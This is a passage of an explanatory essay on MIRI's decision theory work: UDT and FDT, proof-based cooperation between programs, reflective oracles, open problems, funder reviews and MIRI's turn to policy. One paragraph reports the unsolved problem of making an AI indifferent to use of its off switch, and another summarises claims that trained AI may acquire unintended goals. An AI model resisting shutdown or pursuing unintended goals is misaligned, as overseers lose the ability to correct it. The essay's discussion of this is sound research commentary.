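and she should buy at any price below about 67 cents. If the experimenter honors only one ticket however often he wakes her, the limit is 50 cents. Either way she can bet well without settling which probability is correct. *Another attempt to explain UDT* describes the idea as acting as though one were all of one's copies at once.

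This looks like the same kind of deconfusion as learning why ∞ − ∞ has no single value. The philosophers' objections to FDT show that people still dispute what the theories recommend, but the dispute is now about a definite rule.

### Programs that read each other's code

The cooperation result is about games where each player submits a program that reads the other players' code before it acts. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines a program equilibrium as a set of programs where no player could do better by submitting a different one while the others keep theirs.

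In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that this allows cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. His program, now known as CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program is identical to it, character for character, and otherwise defects. But two players who both want to cooperate will fail to do so if one of their programs contains an extra space.

In 2014 a group including Yudkowsky, Christiano and the MIRI researcher Benja Fallenstein published programs that search for proofs about each other's behavior instead. A later version, DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", cooperates if it finds a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects.

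It is not obvious what DupocBot does when it meets a copy of itself. Each program seems to need a proof that the other will find a proof, and so on forever, which suggests that both will defect. They cooperate, because of Löb's theorem, the same result that made Demski's program miss the grocery store:

1. Let *C* be the sentence "DupocBot cooperates with its copy".
2. If *C* has a short enough proof, DupocBot will find it and cooperate, which makes *C* true.
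3. The formal system can work this out from the code. It can therefore prove that if *C* has a short enough proof, then *C* is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a sentence can also prove the sentence itself. So *C* has a proof.
5. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

The ordinary theorem doesn't give the length of the proof. Andrew Critch, then at MIRI, proved a version for searches limited to proofs of a maximum length, which shows that the programs cooperate if that maximum is large enough.

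Nobody can exploit DupocBot either, as long as its formal system proves only true statements. In one version of the game, mutual cooperation pays each player $2, mutual defection pays each $1, and a lone defector gets $3 while the other player gets nothing. A program that defects against DupocBot gets $1, because there is no proof that it cooperates and so DupocBot defects too, while a program that cooperates gets at most $2. When two DupocBots play each other, each gets $2, so neither player would gain by switching to a different program.

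*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) writes out the theory in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It also settles how DupocBot fares against CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Critch and two colleagues left this question open in 2022.

Programs can also cooperate by simulating each other, but two programs that only do this will never finish. Caspar Oesterheld found a way around this problem in 2019. Suppose a program cooperates 5% of the time without running a simulation, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations lasts 20 steps on average and always ends in cooperation. A program that always defects against this one earns 0.05 × $3 + 0.95 × $1 = $1.10 on average,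 less than the $2 from mutual cooperation.

These results give a surprising answer to Soares's question about cooperation, but they do less to settle which decision theory is right. A player who follows CDT would be willing to submit DupocBot against DupocBot, because that causes the other program to cooperate. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so the theorem shows that cooperation is possible but doesn't show that players will arrive at it.

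### Agents that predict each other

Soares's question about learning arises when an agent considers a list of possible strategies for its opponent, predicts what the opponent will do and plays the best response. Working out the best response usually takes more computation than any strategy on the list, so the agent's own strategy isn't on it. When two agents of this kind play each other, neither one's list includes the strategy the other is actually using.

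Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano addressed this in 2015 with an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. It answers questions about programs that can consult the oracle, and it may answer at random when either definite answer would prove false. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program is more likely to output 1 than 0, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, so neither answer is wrong. Agents with access to the oracle can include each other among their hypotheses.

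Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) used this device to extend AIXI in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Most of them work at Google, and one of them, Marcus Hutter, invented AIXI. Their agents predict their own actions along with everything else, so each agent treats what it is about to do as evidence of what similar agents will do, and it cooperates with its copy.

Their agents also tend to expect other agents to be similar to them, because they give more weight to worlds with shorter descriptions. If describing one agent takes 100 bits, describing two unrelated agents takes about 200. Describing two copies takes only a little over 100, because the description can include the program once, with an instruction to run it twice.

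This is good evidence that people outside MIRI could adopt and build on its concepts, which Soares considered part of deconfusion. But the agents reason according to EDT, and Meulemans and colleagues noted that FDT's counterfactuals still lacked a proper mathematical definition.

### What the theories still lack

When asked what remained unsolved, Demski answered that FDT needs a notion of logical causality to determine what else would change if the agent's output changed, and that none had appeared. Suppose one program computes a function, another computes the same function with different code, and a third uses a shortcut that gives the wrong answer one time in a million. If the first program had given a different answer, the second presumably would have too, but it is much less clear what the third would have done.

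Demski worried that UDT fits badly with logical induction. UDT needs a prior that already contains everything the agent might learn, so that learning only selects among possibilities. A logical inductor starts out, in Demski's words, "really ignorant" and develops new structure in its beliefs as it runs, so its early beliefs are a poor basis for choosing a policy to follow for life.

Counterfactual mugging shows what can go wrong if the predictor uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin. She asks for $100 if the digit is odd. If it is even, she pays $10,000 to agents who would have paid. Let *q* be the probability the agent gives to an even digit when it chooses its policy. Paying is then worth

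$$10{,}000\,q - 100\,(1-q)$$

dollars. An inductor that has run for a reasonable time gives *q* = 0.5, so paying is worth $4,950. One that has barely started might give *q* = 0.005, so paying is worth −$49.50 and the agent refuses. One that has run long enough to compute the digit, and finds that it is odd, also refuses. The agent has to choose its policy somewhere in between, and UDT doesn't say when.

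Demski's example of mutual blackmail, where two players cooperate only 1% of the time, shows a third gap. Let each player cooperate with probability *x*, and suppose that both will defect forever if either departs from this. With the payoffs above, each player expects

$$2x^2 + 3x(1-x) + (1-x)^2 = 1 + x$$

dollars a round. A player who defects outright gets 1 + 2*x* once and $1 in every later round. This gains *x* dollars now and loses *x* dollars in each round to come, so with two or more rounds left it doesn't pay.

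The argument is the same whether *x* is 1% or 100%, so players can settle at $1.01 as stably as at $2. Neither player can improve the outcome alone. If *x* is 1%, a player who cooperates with certainty expects 2 cents in that round, and the other player then defects forever. Agents that simulate each other can get stuck at a low payoff in this way even in a single game, so Demski wanted to know how they could avoid it without becoming easy to exploit.

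Simulations by Duclaux and colleagues offer some hope. More successful programs spread through the population, and cooperation became more common when programs could learn more about each other. But the result depends on which programs are in the population, and it doesn't explain how a single agent should reason its way out of a bad arrangement.

### Dai's longer list

By 2023 Dai thought UDT had made decision theory look harder. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he listed seven problems, said most were wide open, and was no longer sure UDT was on the right track. He suggested philosophers might have been more interested if MIRI had presented its work as a source of new puzzles instead of a clear advance, but he decided this criticism was probably unfair because he hadn't objected when MIRI sent him drafts.

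In one of his problems, a favorite argument of one-boxers counts against them. Suppose 90% of a population follows UDT and 10% follows CDT, nobody can tell who is who, and people meet at random to play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. If the UDT agents all cooperate, each expects 0.9 × $2 = $1.80. If they all defect, each gets $1. So they cooperate, and the CDT agents expect 0.9 × $3 + 0.1 × $1 = $2.80.

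One reply is that the CDT agents benefit only because they are a minority, since any small group that others mistake for their own kind would benefit too. Dai answered that a UDT minority would not. If only 10% of agents follow UDT, cooperating would earn them 0.1 × $2 = $0.20, so they defect and everyone gets $1. A CDT agent in the first population therefore has no reason to want to change theories.

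Another problem is a race to commit. In a standoff, the first agent to commit to a hard line may force the other to give way. An agent that thinks first may find that its opponent has already committed, so each has a reason to commit before thinking. UDT also assumes that an agent can read its own source code. People can't, and Dai didn't know how they should reason about whether others decide as they do.

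Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician working on a theory of learning agents, disagreed that the problems were wide open. She thought they all came down to two questions she was already studying, and that her progress supported the intuition behind UDT, though not the early attempts to formalize it. While writing a fuller explanation, she found that some of her claims were wrong and corrected them. Dai remained unconvinced because, in his experience, philosophical problems that look nearly solved usually turn out to have more problems behind them.

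### Whether new puzzles are progress

Yudkowsky would count some of these puzzles as progress. In comments that Soares published alongside his own, Yudkowsky described people who joke that holding an AI system's off switch would be dangerous. He thought they make progress when they see that nobody knows how to make a system indifferent to whether someone uses the switch. Stuart Armstrong proposed the first solution, which failed completely, but Yudkowsky still thought it had moved people well beyond the joke.

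Dai's population puzzle passes this test because it corrects a belief people might easily hold, that agents with a better decision theory always end up richer. Kosoy went further and argued that no theory could be best against every opponent. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed toward each other, and each wants to go straight while the other swerves. Any sensible theory swerves against a "rock", a driver who always goes straight. Two drivers who follow the same theory can't both get the outcome they want, so the rock does better against the theory than the theory does against itself. Anyone who understands this can stop looking for a theory that does best against every opponent.

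Other puzzles on the list may show only that UDT is mistaken. UDT doesn't allow an agent to care about itself more than about its copies, yet people seem to do so. If a better theory of choice allows such preferences, then the puzzle was about UDT rather than agency. Counting both solutions and new problems as success is also risky, because almost any research would then succeed. It was useful to identify the lack of an account of logical causation, but people who knew about this problem in 2018 still hadn't solved it by 2023.

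In *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), MIRI rated its own progress in each year from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). Decision theory got a 3 ("modest") in 2015, 2016 and 2017. The category that included logical uncertainty got a 5 in 2015 and 2016, so MIRI thought its largest advances in those years were outside decision theory. That category fell to a 2 in 2017.

### The 2016 reviews

In 2016, Open Philanthropy tried to find out how good MIRI's research was. Its twelve reviewers included four of its own technical advisers, two of whom, Steinhardt and Amodei, had debated Yudkowsky in 2013. MIRI chose five results, and the reviewers assessed the four that existed in writing. None of the four was about decision theory, so the reviews are only indirect evidence about the decision theory research.

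Overall, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers broadly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave it $500,000 instead.

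Reviewers were more impressed by one paper, for which Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar had built software that lets a proof checker reason about proof checkers like itself. It can do this through as many layers as the user is willing to assume are sound. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an outside expert estimated that only about 20 people in the world could have started such a project right away. One of the advisers also found the paper impressive, but wasn't excited about it as safety research, doubting that future AI systems would reason by proving theorems.

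Soares had predicted much of this. For one paper on logical uncertainty, he gave a 20% chance that an outside reviewer would call it good, 60% for "meh" and 20% for bad. For another, he gave 8%, 57% and 35%. He agreed that neither was compelling alone. One described a way to respect logical relations, so that the probabilities of mutually exclusive claims add up to at most 1, and the other a way to learn patterns, such as sevens being as common as threes among the digits of π. The simplest methods for the two tasks didn't work together, and the attempt to combine them produced logical induction.

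MIRI (2016) called the criticisms reasonable, but thought logical induction showed that the earlier papers had been steps in the right direction. Soares traced most of his disagreement with the advisers to two questions. Compared with them, he thought it would be harder to align a very capable system without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and easier for basic research to influence what kind of powerful AI people built first.

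He gained some support the next year. A machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation reviewed logical induction very favorably, and Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy remained skeptical because of most of the advisers' opinions, and had become more confident only that the research had some real chance of being extremely valuable.

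MIRI had also warned that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed in the time they had, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that is right, their lack of enthusiasm is only weak evidence against the research, but donors also have few ways to find out if the research has failed.

### Results that nobody outside could check

In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most new results private, which left donors with even fewer results to look at. Soares gave several reasons. Ideas that clarify alignment might also help people build more capable AI, and it is hard to tell in advance which ones will. Researchers said they thought more freely when they didn't have to consider this risk before having an idea. He also thought that explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time and helped few outsiders.

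The policy applied mainly to new projects alongside agent foundations. MIRI wanted to find an alternative to gradient descent that people could understand and aim, and it was writing software to test its intuitions. Soares reported that he had found a solution to the original problem of how agents can build successors they trust. He expected a paper "soon" or "at least, eventually".

He expected the policy to reduce scientific feedback from visitors and researchers elsewhere. This was a serious drawback, because mistakes in this kind of research are so hard for the researchers themselves to notice. MIRI's yearly ratings left out work that it didn't expect to publish soon. So after 2018, outsiders could judge the published decision theory but had to rely on MIRI's own account of much of the rest.

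### MIRI's verdict on itself

In MIRI's strategy update of December 2020, Soares wrote that the private research directions begun in 2017 had largely failed, in the sense that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in this work to make it their main focus. Outsiders couldn't learn much from the failure because they had never seen the details.

In 2022 Bensinger reported that Yudkowsky and Soares felt their past alignment research had failed, and that they knew of no new direction promising enough to focus on. But as he understood their view, the research had produced results and was still producing them, though too slowly to matter before very capable AI arrived. Some MIRI researchers were continuing with the older topics. Yudkowsky and Soares were mainly judging the pace of the research, which leaves open whether the decision theory was sound.

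MIRI's 2024 strategy put policy and public communication ahead of research. That June it announced that its agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave to work independently, because Yudkowsky and Soares had become more pessimistic about getting significant results in time.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that developers grow AI systems by training and don't understand the result, that such systems will end up with goals nobody intended, and that people won't get a second chance if a superintelligent one goes wrong. MIRI had made recognizably the same diagnosis in 2018. In 2025 it still held four of the five premises in its case for theory, and had given up only the belief that the theory could be developed in time.

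Without that belief, MIRI had to change its remedy. In 2018 it hoped to give developers better concepts before they built such a system. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares wanted governments to stop everyone from building one, and MIRI's technical governance team published a draft international agreement to do this. Accepting this argument or carrying out the remedy doesn't require a solution to Newcomb's problem.

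### Who continues the work

Parts of the research have moved to universities and companies. Duclaux and colleagues are mostly at ETH Zürich and EuroSafeAI, and the group behind the self-predicting agents is mostly at Google. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws on Dai's 2009 post and on MIRI's papers about reflective oracles. Oesterheld and Emery Cooper, who study how language models answer Newcomb-like questions, also work on program equilibrium. The Cooperative AI Foundation, Polaris Ventures and a fund belonging to the investor Jaan Tallinn supported *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024).

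Independent researchers such as Altair stay closer to MIRI's original aim of understanding what an agent is. The academic groups mostly ask narrower questions about how programs and learning agents interact. They can settle some of these questions with a proof, which readers can check without sharing MIRI's view of AI risk.
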